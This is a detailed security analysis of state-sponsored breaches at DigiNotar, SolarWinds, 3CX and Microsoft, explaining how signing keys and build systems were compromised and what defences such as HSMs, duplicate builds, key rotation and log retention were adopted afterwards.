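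DigiNotar's intruder could use the keys only while connected to the company's servers. The last known false certificates date from 20 July, and the intruder's last traces in the network from 24 July. A copied key would have let the intruder keep making certificates outside the network, for any website, until browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether.

How much this helps depends on how long the forgeries stay valid. The false Google certificate was valid for two years. If the payroll company from the first section has an HSM that signs session tokens lasting an hour, an intruder who controls the login server for one night will have no working tokens by the next afternoon. If the HSM signs two-year certificates instead, the intruder could use the ones forged that night for up to two years.

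It also depends on whether the company can tell what the key has signed. DigiNotar could not, because it kept its certificate software's logs on the servers the intruder had taken over. Of the 531 false certificates in these logs, 198 had no matching certificate in the databases. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could pick out the 531 only because the certificates had conspicuous names, such as those of the CIA and Facebook. The intruder could have made others that looked just like a customer's, so no one could cancel all the forgeries and keep the genuine certificates.

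On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began to treat every certificate missing from its office records as revoked. Google's database of issued session tokens works on the same principle, but the change came too late for DigiNotar. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, most browser makers that had not already done so followed, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

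With a log on a separate machine, DigiNotar might have known which certificates to cancel. It did keep its firewall logs on a separate management server, and the investigators used them to trace much of the intruder's route.

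## SolarWinds and 3CX: intruders in the build system

DigiNotar's hardware security module signed whatever the certificate servers sent it, so the intruder didn't need to copy the keys. Software companies have a similar weak point. They sign each program before shipping it, so an intruder who alters the program just before signing gets the company's genuine signature on the altered version. State hackers did this at SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors other organisations' networks, and later at 3CX, which makes phone software for businesses.

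### Why the build system is a target

Suppose the payroll company from the first section also sells a program that customers install on their own computers. The company signs the program as it leaves the build system, and a customer's computer checks the signature before installing an update. A valid signature shows that the program came from the payroll company and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that it matches the code the programmers wrote.

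An intruder in the build system can exploit that gap by altering the program before the company signs it. The company's ordinary update service then delivers the altered program to every customer. Keeping the signing key in an HSM doesn't prevent this, because the intruder never touches the key.

Other places to tamper with the software are less attractive to intruders. The source repository records every change, and other programmers read the code. A finished program on the download server already carries a signature, which any change would invalidate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later sued SolarWinds, accusing it of misleading investors about its security. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2023), an outside researcher warned the company in November 2019 that the password for its download server, "solarwinds123", was publicly available. An intruder could have used it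 to replace an update, but not to sign the replacement. The SEC traced the breach to a different route.

### More than a year of preparation

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, dated the earliest suspicious activity the company had found to September 2019. Four months later, *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that the intruders had been in the company's software development environment and internal systems, including its Microsoft Office 365 accounts, for at least nine months before October 2019. They must therefore have got in by about January 2019. SolarWinds could not establish how, but thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing passwords or tricking an employee.

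Krebs on Security (2021) reports that in October 2019 SolarWinds sent its customers an Orion update containing the intruders' harmless test code. Nobody noticed the code. On 20 February 2020 the intruders began inserting a working back door, now known as Sunburst, and SolarWinds shipped it in Orion releases between March and June. In June the intruders removed their code from the build environment.

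SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, after a security firm that was itself a victim found the back door in Orion. SolarWinds had already investigated reports from two customers that it now thinks may have been related, but had not found the cause. According to the SEC, a US government agency had told SolarWinds in June that its Orion software was trying to contact unknown websites.

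SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* reports that the United States and other governments have officially linked the hackers to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In January 2021, SolarWinds said it had not verified the hackers' identity itself, and CrowdStrike, a security firm that worked on the investigation, had not named a culprit either.

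### How the intruders altered Orion

The best technical account is CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, which draws on an analysis of one of the build servers. The intruders had left a program there that waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a copy containing the back door, and restored the original when the build finished.

SolarWinds therefore found no changes in the source repository, and a programmer who read every line of Orion there would not have seen the back door. To avoid causing errors, the intruders' program swapped the original file only if it was the exact version they had planned for. A failed build would have led the developers to investigate.

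CrowdStrike concluded that the intruders understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote the tool they used to tamper with it. They had plenty of time to learn this. SolarWinds found that they had also moved files that probably held source code for Orion and other products, though it could not recover the contents. Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the Aurora group similarly wanted to know how companies get their code into production.

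They seem to have tampered with only one. SolarWinds has not found Sunburst in any of its more than 70 other products.

### What separated the build servers from the office

SolarWinds has published little about how the intruders reached its build system, and the fullest description comes from the SEC, which sued the company. The SEC alleged that in January 2019 the intruders logged in to the corporate VPN with stolen credentials, from a device SolarWinds did not manage. It said they could then reach the entire network and moved between its "corporate and software development zones". They used several accounts with administrator rights, and the SEC claimed that most employees had such rights at one time or another.

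SolarWinds (2023) rejected this account, saying that the VPN had no vulnerability and that the company restricted what unmanaged devices could reach. TechTarget reports that SolarWinds also denied that the Russians had entered through the VPN.

The court case did not settle the dispute. According to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, the court threw out most of the claims in July 2024. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 "in the exercise of its discretion", according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). The lawsuit was about what SolarWinds had told investors, so its dismissal doesn't show that the SEC was wrong about the intruders' route.

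The internal documents the SEC quoted are better evidence than its conclusions, because SolarWinds' own staff wrote them before anyone knew about the breach. In August 2018 a network engineer warned that anyone with ordinary login details could connect from any device and "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". A year later, when the intruders were already inside, staff wrote in an internal review that access to critical systems was "inappropriate".

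SolarWinds' repairs also suggest that the internal barriers were weak. The company tightened its firewall rules to "further limit" traffic between internal machines and extended multi-factor login, which requires more than a password. The word "further" implies that some limits already existed. The build system counts as "crossed" if those limits were a real barrier, and as "not separated" if an ordinary staff or administrator account passed straight through them. The intruders certainly got in, but no public account describes the boundary well enough to choose between these labels, so the build system is "not determined". The outcome for SolarWinds' source code is also "not determined", because the company could not tell what was in the files the intruders moved.

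### From 18,000 downloads to about 100 victims

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an Orion release with the back door. SolarWinds estimates that the intruders later hacked fewer than 100 of them. The company had an interest in a low figure, but the SEC, which had an interest in a high one, put the number at approximately 100.

Some customers never installed the update. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the back door could not contact the intruders for instructions. SolarWinds inferred from a sample of internet address lookups that only a very small proportion of the remaining customers' servers had any contact with the intruders' control server. The intruders had apparently chosen their targets from many possible victims.

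Some customers had installed the malicious program on Orion servers that had no internet access. The program had a valid signature, so it passed the signature check, and the servers it ran on monitored the customers' networks. The intruders still could do nothing with it, because the servers' outgoing connections were blocked.

The figure of 100 covers only victims of the Orion back door. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* warned in January 2021 that the same intruders had other ways in, including abusing legitimate accounts. Technology firms were among those that received the update, and ITPro's *SolarWinds claims the SEC is spinning a "false narrative" over SUNBURST response* lists Microsoft, Intel and Cisco as targets. Microsoft published the most about what the intruders did next.

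### Source code at Microsoft

Microsoft found the tampered Orion software in its own network and removed it. On 31 December 2020, Microsoft (2020) disclosed that it had also seen unusual activity in a small number of internal accounts, and that someone had used one to view source code. The account had no permission to change code or engineering systems, and Microsoft confirmed that nobody had made changes.

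Microsoft said that viewing its code did not raise its risk. The company lets its staff read much of one another's code, as in an open-source project, so it doesn't rely on the code staying secret and plans its defences on the assumption that attackers already know it.

The findings in the final report, in February 2021, were slightly worse. Microsoft (2021) said that the intruder first viewed a file in late November and kept trying to get back in until early January. In most of the repositories involved, the intruder opened only a few files that came up in searches. In a small number, the intruder had more access and in some cases downloaded code, including parts of the Azure cloud platform's security and identity systems and of the Exchange mail software.

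The intruder was searching for secrets, such as passwords and keys that a programmer might have left in the code. Microsoft forbids leaving secrets in code and scans for violations. After the breach, it checked current and older versions of the repositories and found no working production credentials.

Microsoft's argument about risk is reasonable but incomplete. Reading the code of a well-designed login system does not let anyone in if the code contains no secrets. But the code may still contain undiscovered flaws, as Google's login code may, and flaws in the identity code would be the most useful to an attacker. The argument also depends on programmers always keeping secrets out of the code, and Microsoft had to check that they had done so after the intruder had already viewed it. Intruders took more of Microsoft's source code in a separate breach that began in 2023.

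Microsoft chose not to separate its source code from the systems the intruders reached, so this report labels the code "not separated". It labels the production environment "held". Microsoft found no evidence that the intruders had reached production services or customer data, and Microsoft (2021) later reported no evidence of changes to its build systems or finished programs. Microsoft is the only source for these findings. However, the "held" label is better supported than usual, because the searches for credentials suggest that the intruders were trying to get further in, rather than leaving with what they had come for.

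### 3CX and the trading program

In late March 2023, 3CX disclosed that its desktop apps for Windows and macOS contained malicious code. The company said it had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users (Krebs on Security, 2023). It hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and published the main findings in *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*.

The 3CX breach began in 2022, when an employee installed a tampered version of a trading program called X_TRADER on a personal computer. The program came from the website of its maker, Trading Technologies, and carried a valid digital signature. Trading Technologies had reportedly retired it two years earlier but left it available for download.

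Malware in the installer gave the intruders control of the computer, and Mandiant believes they used it to steal the employee's 3CX login. Two days after infecting the computer, they logged in to 3CX's VPN. Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* reports that this login gave them administrator-level access to 3CX's systems. They moved through the network, collecting more credentials, and eventually took over the build environments for the Windows and macOS apps.

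3CX's build systems were probably "not separated". The first item in its security plan after the breach was to rebuild the network, "starting with a dedicated build environment that's hardened and isolated", which suggests it did not have one before. The outcome at Trading Technologies is "not determined". The malware's valid signature means the intruders either got the company to sign it, as happened at SolarWinds, or could use the company's signing key.

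Mandiant has high confidence that the group has ties to North Korea. Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023) reports that Google's researchers had already linked an earlier compromise of the Trading Technologies website to hackers backed by the North Korean government.

As with Orion, the intruders followed up on only some of the computers they could have reached. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, notes that they later targeted victims in defence and cryptocurrency. A CISA spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that security researchers had spared many potential victims significant harm. The public learned of the tampered app within weeks or months, compared with most of a year for Orion, though the intruders had been in 3CX's network since 2022.

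### Building the software twice

SolarWinds' first repair addressed the intruders' method, which was to swap a source file during the build. Starting with the Orion release of 25 January 2021, the company traced each finished program back to the source files used to build it and compared them with the files in the repository, so that a swapped file would show up as a mismatch.

SolarWinds then designed a more general defence, which its *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) describes. The company builds each program in two separate environments and compares the results. Programmers use the standard environment every day. The validation environment repeats the work, but it has no internet connection and almost nobody has access to it. A third environment runs security checks on the code. The system creates build machines for a single task and destroys them afterwards,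 so an intruder cannot stay on one for months. It also keeps a signed record of every step.

The comparison relies on digests. A digest is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. If the payroll company builds its program in environments A and B from the same source code, it can check that:

digest(program from A) = digest(program from B)

If an intruder adds a back door in A only, the two digests differ, and the company knows something is wrong before it ships the program, even if it doesn't know what the back door looks like.

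Untampered builds often differ too. Many build tools write the current time into the finished file, so two builds of the same code made at different times have different digests. SolarWinds could remove such details from its Java programs but not from the Windows installers it sends to customers, so it compared the components inside the installers. For programs that use Microsoft's .NET framework, Microsoft was still working on the necessary feature in its build tool, MSBuild, according to the white paper. Orion, the product the intruders had attacked, was built with MSBuild, so the method was harder to apply to it.

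When it works, the comparison would catch tampering on a single build machine, as at SolarWinds, but would miss an intruder who made the same change in both environments. SolarWinds' answer, in its May 2021 update, was to give each environment separate user credentials, with no account that has rights in more than one. At 3CX, intruders took over two build environments after collecting credentials around the network, and they might well have taken over a duplicate too if the same accounts had access to it.

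The comparison also can't detect malicious code that is already in the source repository or in a component from another supplier, because both environments would build the same back door. SolarWinds acknowledges the danger from suppliers and cites Codecov, a programming tool that hackers compromised in 2021, which affected many of the companies that used it. The company now takes outside components only from an internal store and checks whether their code has changed while the version number stayed the same. A component that was malicious when it first arrived could still pass that check.

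Building software twice also does not prevent theft of information. The intruders who broke into F5 took source code and information about unpatched flaws, although investigators found no sign that they had altered the company's builds.

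## Microsoft, 2021 to 2023: a signing key taken from an isolated system

In the spring of 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials using forged login tokens. They had signed the tokens with one of Microsoft's secret keys, which under company policy should never have left the isolated production environment. This breach is the closest public test of whether such isolation stops state hackers, because Microsoft's production environment had dedicated accounts, secure workstations and no email or web browsing. The internal barriers at SolarWinds and 3CX were weak or have not been described in detail. The key still got out of Microsoft's environment, and the company did not know how by the time the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024.

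### How a signing key forges a login

When a customer logs in to the payroll company's website, the login service writes a token with the customer's name, the service it is for and an expiry time. It then signs the token with one of a pair of mathematically related keys. The private key makes the signature, and the public key checks it:

signature = Sign(private key, token)

Verify(public key, token, signature) = valid or invalid

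The login service keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which other services use to check a token's signature without contacting the login service. This is fast, but those services rely entirely on the signature. Anyone with a copy of the private key can therefore sign a token in any customer's name on their own computer, and the login service will have no record of it.

A stolen signing key gives access only to services that accept its signature. Microsoft ran separate login systems for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, and for businesses and governments. The stolen key belonged to the consumer system, so it should have given access only to personal mail.

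### The mailboxes

Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. According to the Board, the group was reading mail by 15 May 2023 and reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several of the State Department officials it targeted were preparing for the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing that June.

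The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox, and its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual entries. The alert went off on 16 June. It had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and called Microsoft the same day. Few, if any, other victims had bought this log.

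Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device. Ten days later, it found that the tokens were signed with a consumer key created in 2016 and that its own login system had not issued them. After Microsoft revoked the key, the group tried and failed to make new tokens with it, then went back to phishing the people whose mail it had been reading.

Revoking the key also made it easier to count the victims. Microsoft was no longer signing anything with it, so any further use had to be the group's. DigiNotar never had that certainty. Microsoft's count was still limited, because its standard logs went back only 30 days, and the Board heard that the spying may have started before 15 May.

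Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that the key could sign tokens for many kinds of application besides email. Microsoft told the Board it was confident that the group had used the key only on Exchange Online, its hosted mail service, and thought the group had limited its use to avoid detection.

### The same group as at Google and RSA?

The attribution to China is fairly strong. Microsoft described Storm-0558 as based in China, the Board cites several sources that tie it to the Chinese government, and the FBI and CISA judged the campaign consistent with the work of a highly sophisticated state group.

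The group's earlier history is less certain. After Microsoft disclosed the breach, Google's threat researchers connected at least one "entity" tied to Storm-0558 with the group behind Operation Aurora in 2009 and the theft of SecurID seeds from RSA in 2011. The Board repeats both links but does not publish the evidence, and an "entity" could be a person, a company or a set of servers. People and tools also move between hacking groups over the years.

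If the links are right, the same group targeted Google's login code, then the seeds behind RSA's tokens, and then a Microsoft signing key, each of which would have helped it log in as someone else. The Board gives the links enough weight to criticize Microsoft over them. It found that other large cloud providers had redesigned their login systems after Aurora, as Google did, while Microsoft had not done enough to update its older ones.

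### Why a key from 2016 still worked

The usual protection against a stolen key is regular rotation. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts, but its consumer login system was more than 20 years old, and staff still replaced its keys manually and infrequently. In 2021 a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. It had no system to alert staff to the age of active keys.

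Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, according to the Board, but delayed this because it had difficulty strengthening the consumer system. If Microsoft had kept to the plan, the key would already have been useless for more than two years when the group attacked the State Department.

### Why a consumer key opened business mail

A service that receives a token has to check that the signature is valid and that the key used to sign it is allowed to sign for that type of account. Microsoft's mail system checked only the signature.

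Microsoft traces the mistake to September 2018, when it began publishing its consumer and business public keys in a single list for applications that served both kinds of customer. It updated the instructions to explain which key was valid for which account, but it did not add that check to the shared code that programmers used to verify signatures. In 2022 the mail system switched to the combined list. Its developers assumed that the shared code checked both the signature and the account type, so the system began accepting requests for business email signed with a consumer key.

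The Board says that nobody knows when the group discovered this, and Microsoft guesses that the group found it by trial and error. Anyone who stole the key before 2022 could not have planned to use it on government mail, because the flaw did not yet exist there. They would have been stealing a key to personal accounts, which gained most of its value later, when a mistake introduced the flaw.

The Board found that without this flaw, the breach would have been far narrower and would not have affected the State or Commerce departments. The flaw was unrelated to where Microsoft kept the key. Even if a company isolates a key well, trusting its signature too widely makes a theft much more damaging.

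### Microsoft's two explanations

Microsoft published its explanation of the theft on 6 September 2023 and corrected it on 12 March 2024. Both versions concern a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved when the program fails so that engineers can find out what went wrong. If the program was using a secret key when it failed, the snapshot may contain the key.

| Question | September 2023 | March 2024 |
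|---|---|---|
| Did a crash dump contain the key? | Yes. The consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, and a timing bug let the key into the dump | Microsoft has found no dump with the key in it. The bug affected only whether a dump could leave the signing environment |
| Did the dump leave production? | Yes. It went to a debugging system on the corporate network, as was standard | It could have. Microsoft's rules did not prohibit this then, but they do now |
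| How did the group get the key? | Most probably through an engineer's account with access to the debugging system. No log shows the theft | The leading hypothesis is still that the key left through operational errors and that the group found it through an engineer's account |

Microsoft's first account included a date, a bug and a route from the isolated network to the office network. The company also said it had corrected the bug and the failures to spot the key. Readers could reasonably conclude that it had solved the case.

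The correction withdrew the central claim that the crash dump contained the key. According to the Board, Microsoft realised the error soon after publishing and no longer considered the crash dump theory more likely than others. It told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the vulnerability could not judge their own risk. The Record reports that the Board raised the matter in several meetings before Microsoft published a correction.

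Many retellings still give only Microsoft's first explanation. Computer Weekly, for example, describes the dump moving to the debugging system with the key undetected inside it, and calls theft from there the most likely explanation "by some margin". That fairly summarizes what Microsoft said in September 2023, but Microsoft has since withdrawn the claim, so theft from the debugging system is not the established cause.

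### 46 hypotheses and no answer

According to the Board, Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from an insider who took the key when Microsoft created it to an attacker with a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would notice if it did. Nine months later, no team had found an answer.

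Microsoft lacked the logs to show how or when the group took the key, which could have happened at any time between the key's creation in 2016 and the spring of 2023. The company searched for a breach of the signing system's perimeter and for a malicious insider, and found no evidence of either. The Board adds that the group may also have taken other keys and sensitive data, a question that was still open when the review ended.

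The best lead is an earlier intrusion. In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's computer. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account and let that computer connect to its network. The group captured the engineer's session token and used it to log in as a Microsoft employee.

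The group had access between April and August 2021 and went through documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. The company thinks the group was looking for information about how Azure manages its services and identities. These documents could be opened with an ordinary staff login, so they count as "not separated". The group was looking for much the same kind of information as the Aurora intruders.

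Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, mainly because it knows of no other time when Storm-0558 was in its network, but it has given the Board no specific evidence of a connection. The intrusion shows how the group could have reached the office side of the boundary. The group used a computer that belonged to another company when it was infected, so Microsoft's defences against phishing of its own staff did not apply.

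### Did the key leave, or did the group go in?

The breach counts as "leaked" if the key had already left production when the group took it, and as "crossed" if the group got into the signing system unnoticed.

Some circumstantial evidence supports a leak. Microsoft's rules at one time allowed engineers to move crash dumps out of production to the corporate network, and Microsoft has admitted that its tools for finding stray secrets have limitations. The group also controlled an account that, according to Microsoft, had access to the debugging system on the corporate network. No similar chain of events is known for a break-in to the signing system itself.

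But nobody has found a copy of the key anywhere along this route. Microsoft searched its network for one, and by the end of the Board's review it had no evidence that anyone had moved the key improperly. A leak is still possible, because a dump from 2021 could have been deleted long before the search, but the only reason to suspect one is that the opportunity existed.

The main evidence against a crossing is that Microsoft found no trace of one. Most of the records that might have held a trace were gone, which weakens this evidence. If a skilled group had entered the signing system in 2018 and left within a day, an investigator might have found nothing five years later. The Board also relied on Microsoft for this finding, since it questioned the company but did not search its systems. Microsoft has some interest in the answer, because a mishandled file is less damaging to a cloud provider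 than a state group inside its login system.

The key's age fits either a leak or a break-in. An intruder who entered the signing system in 2023 would probably have taken a newer key, not one from 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in 2021. So the group probably either broke in years earlier, when the key was still new, or found an old copy that had leaked.

A leak therefore seems somewhat more likely, but not by enough to support a conclusion, so the label for the signing key is "not determined". The case does show that Microsoft's separation, as the company ran it, failed to keep a state group from getting a key that should have stayed inside. It doesn't show that state hackers can break into a well-isolated production environment. It also doesn't show that isolation works as long as staff follow the rules, which is the lesson many people drew from the first explanation.

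Customers have to be able to reach their mailboxes over the internet, so the check on the token's signature, rather than the production boundary, was supposed to keep everyone else out. The group could pass that check without access to Microsoft's administrators or their workstations.

### The Board's verdict

The Board concluded that the breach was preventable and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture. As further evidence, it cited a Russian intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email that the company disclosed during the review. The Board acknowledged that Microsoft had separated its corporate and production environments, but found that the company had not protected the consumer signing key well enough.

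This judgement holds under either reading. Someone obtained a working copy of the key, so at some point it must have existed in a form that could be copied. If Microsoft had created the key inside a hardware security module (HSM) and never let it out, no crash dump could have contained it, and an intruder in the signing system could have used it only while they had access, as at DigiNotar. The Board accepts that conventional HSMs may be impractical for very large services, but it asks for the same principle to be applied in another way, by keeping keys in an isolated system that releases them as little as possible.

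Secure storage is only one of eight technical controls that the Board proposes for cloud providers. Most of the rest limit the damage once a key or token is out:

- Frequent automatic rotation, for example every month, makes a stolen key expire. This alone would have stopped a key from 2016.
- A separate key for each customer means that a thief with one key can impersonate only that customer's users.
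- A database of issued tokens, like the one Google built, exposes any token that the provider did not issue.
- Tokens tied to one session or request are useless to someone who copies them, as the group did with the engineer's token in 2021.
- One shared, correct piece of code for checking tokens prevents mistakes like the mail system's.
- Hidden details in genuine tokens can give away a forger who doesn't know to include them, though a careful one may notice and copy them.
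- Logs that link every token to the login it came from make a forgery easier to trace.

The Board says that one or more of the large providers already used each of these, so they were practical. For instance, the Amazon and Oracle designs, as the Board describes them, do not depend on one key that signs for everybody. Amazon's cloud service gives each user or role its own key and derives narrower signing keys from it, so that a signature authorises only one specific action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair.

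The Board also wanted providers to log all access to their keys, and to keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. Under that rule, Microsoft's logs would have gone back to 2016. Investigators would have had a record of who had opened the key store, though it might not have led them to the thief.

### What Microsoft has changed

Within about ten days of revoking the key, Microsoft fixed the flaw in the mail system and replaced its other signing keys with new ones from the business system's infrastructure, which it considered safer. Larger changes came under the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that began in November 2023.

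Microsoft changed its key storage first. Since 2024, the HSM service has held the consumer and business signing keys. It also creates them and rotates them automatically, according to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). In April 2025, Microsoft reported that it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and would move the business service next. The processor encrypts these machines' memory so that someone who controls the underlying computer can't read it. By November 2025, about 95% of the business service's signing machines had moved, according to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*.

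Microsoft's wording leaves it unclear whether the keys ever leave the HSMs. According to the April 2025 update, they are stored in HSMs "and virtualization-based security in Windows", which is an isolated part of a computer's memory. Signing servers may hold a working copy of a key there, perhaps because an HSM alone would be too slow for Microsoft's volume of logins. If so, protecting the signing machines matters as much as protecting the HSMs, and the 5% that had not moved by November 2025 were a real gap.

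SecurityWeek said the overhaul was meant to block the key-theft tactic behind the 2023 breach. Since nobody knows what that tactic was, Microsoft has had to guard against several possibilities. Banning the removal of crash dumps from production guards against a key leaking out. Hardware security modules (HSMs) and encrypted memory guard against both a leak and an intruder crossing into production, though an intruder who controls a signing machine might still be able to request signatures.

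Microsoft has also adopted several of the Board's other proposals. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative identity overview* lists objectives that include checking tokens against a record of those issued and dividing up signing keys so that each covers less. Progress on these is harder to measure because in November 2025 Microsoft reported only "high coverage for critical tokens" for the token checks and said it had divided "many key types", without a figure for either. It did give a figure for the mistake that had let a consumer key open business mail, reporting that its standard code now checked more than 94% of the business login tokens used within the company.

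By November 2025, Microsoft also required a locked-down device for all production access across its own cloud accounts. It had removed more of the stored credentials that could let an intruder in one part of its cloud create working tokens for another. Microsoft put this separation at about 94% in April 2025 and 98% that November.

Microsoft reported in July 2026 that phishing-resistant login covers 99.97% of its combinations of users and devices. Such login would not have stopped the 2021 intruders, who copied a token after the engineer had logged in. Microsoft also described network isolation as "scaling across 1 million resources", which may sound more finished than it is. In November 2025, it had about 1.1 million resources in a learning mode, where the new rules do not yet block traffic, and only about 500,000 in enforced mode.

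Two years into the programme, Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) counted five of its 28 objectives as nearly complete and none as finished. All these figures are Microsoft's own. The Board had recommended that CISA check every year which of the controls each large provider uses and publish the results, which would give customers better evidence.

The new rules on logs may matter most if another key is stolen. Microsoft now aims to keep security logs for at least two years, and in November 2025 six of its seven main types of log met its minimum retention standards. For keys that last only a few weeks or months, this comes close to what the Board asked for, but it would have been less useful for a key that stayed active for seven years. In June 2023, two years of logs would have gone back to June 2021. They would have covered the last months of the group's stay in the corporate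 network, but not its arrival or the crash in April 2021.

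## Microsoft, 2023 to 2024: from a test account to source code

In late November 2023, while the Cyber Safety Review Board was still examining the theft of Microsoft's signing key, Russian state hackers got into the company by guessing the password of an old test account. They copied email from senior executives, then used secrets in the stolen mail to access some of Microsoft's source code repositories.

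Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the US and British governments attribute it to the SVR, the Russian intelligence service also linked to the SolarWinds back door. The group later broke into TeamViewer, a remote-access company. Nearly everything known about the Microsoft intrusion comes from Microsoft's own posts and SEC filings.

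### An old test account

The account belonged to a test tenant. A tenant is an organisation's section of Microsoft's cloud, with its own accounts, programs and permissions. Microsoft described this one as a legacy tenant that it did not use for production.

The group got in with a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. This avoids the lockouts that repeated failures on one account often trigger. The group also limited the number of accounts it tried and sent its attempts through home internet connections so that they looked like ordinary traffic. The test account did not have multi-factor login, so the right password was enough to get in.

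Microsoft said that if the same team set up the tenant today, company policy would require multi-factor login. That policy therefore existed by January 2024, but Microsoft had not applied it to this older system. When it disclosed the intrusion on 19 January, Microsoft (2024) promised to apply current standards to its old systems immediately, even if that disrupted its own business.

### The permission that joined the two environments

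The group used a password for a test tenant to find and take over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.

Programs in the cloud can hold their own permissions, as employees do. Suppose the payroll company keeps a separate tenant for testing new software. A programmer there built a small program to test whether payslips could go straight into staff calendars. The program needed access to office mailboxes, which an office administrator approved. The project ended and the programmer left, but nobody withdrew the approval.

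An intruder who takes over the forgotten program can use its permission to read the chief executive's mail, even though the test and office systems have different accounts, share no machines and still appear separate on the company's network diagram. A firewall between the two environments doesn't prevent this if the mail service accepts approved programs from anywhere on the internet. The executive's hardware login key doesn't prevent it either, because the program logs in with its own credentials.

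The intruders at Microsoft similarly used the old application's authority to approve new applications of their own, which could read corporate mailboxes. Microsoft said the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products, which fits this account. After guessing the password, the group mostly used ordinary cloud features, with permissions that should already have been removed.

Multi-factor login would probably have stopped the group at the first step. But anyone who got into the test tenant another way, such as by stealing a session token, could still have used the application to reach the executives' mail. Removing the application's permission would have closed that route to everyone. The mail was only as secure as the weakest system with permission to read it, and firms often protect test systems less carefully because those systems hold nothing valuable.

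Finding such links is hard in a company as large as Microsoft. By September 2024, Microsoft had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants. In April 2025, it reported that the total had reached 6.3 million tenants and that it now automatically registered every new tenant with its security emergency system. One forgotten application had been enough for Midnight Blizzard. Most of the old tenants were probably harmless, but Microsoft could not know which were dangerous without going through them.

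### From email to source code

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 in its logs of how applications were using mailboxes. About a day later, more than six weeks after the intrusion began, it cut off the group's access to the mail, according to the SEC filings reprinted in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024).

The group had accessed only a very small percentage of Microsoft's corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft thought the group was initially looking for information about itself. An intelligence service would want to know how much Microsoft's investigators had learned about its methods.

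On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that in recent weeks it had seen the group use information from the stolen email to gain, or try to gain, further access, including to some source repositories and internal systems. The group was trying "secrets of different types", a phrase that could cover passwords, keys and other login credentials. It had also increased some parts of the attack, such as guessing passwords through password sprays, as much as tenfold in February from an already high level in January.

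The group apparently did some of this after Microsoft had shut it out of the mailboxes. It still had copies of the messages, and the secrets in them would work until someone replaced them. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reported on 9 March that the company was still trying to evict the hackers. To do so, Microsoft had to find the secrets in the stolen mail and get them replaced before the group used them, and it was still finding more eight weeks after cutting off the mail access.

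In its March post, Microsoft did not name the repositories or internal systems, or say whether the group had downloaded any code. Microsoft warned that the group might be using what it had taken to work out where to attack next.

### What Microsoft said about its live services

Microsoft's description of the intrusion changed over time:

| Date | What the group had reached | Live services and customers |
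|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2024 | A very small percentage of corporate email accounts | No evidence of access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems" |
| 8 March 2024 | Also some source repositories and internal systems | "no evidence that Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems have been compromised" |
| Annual report, July 2024 | The group had used information to "gain, or attempt to gain" access to some repositories and internal systems | The attack had affected customers; nothing specific about live services |
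| Annual report, July 2026 | The group had gained access to some repositories and internal systems | The attack had affected customers; nothing specific about live services |

The March assurance is narrower than the one in January. In January, Microsoft said it had found no evidence of access to any production system or to its AI systems. In March, it said only that it had so far found no evidence of a compromise of customer-facing systems. Microsoft also has production systems that customers never use directly, such as the machines that build its software. The change in wording may not mean anything, but it leaves open the possibility that these were among the unnamed "internal systems".

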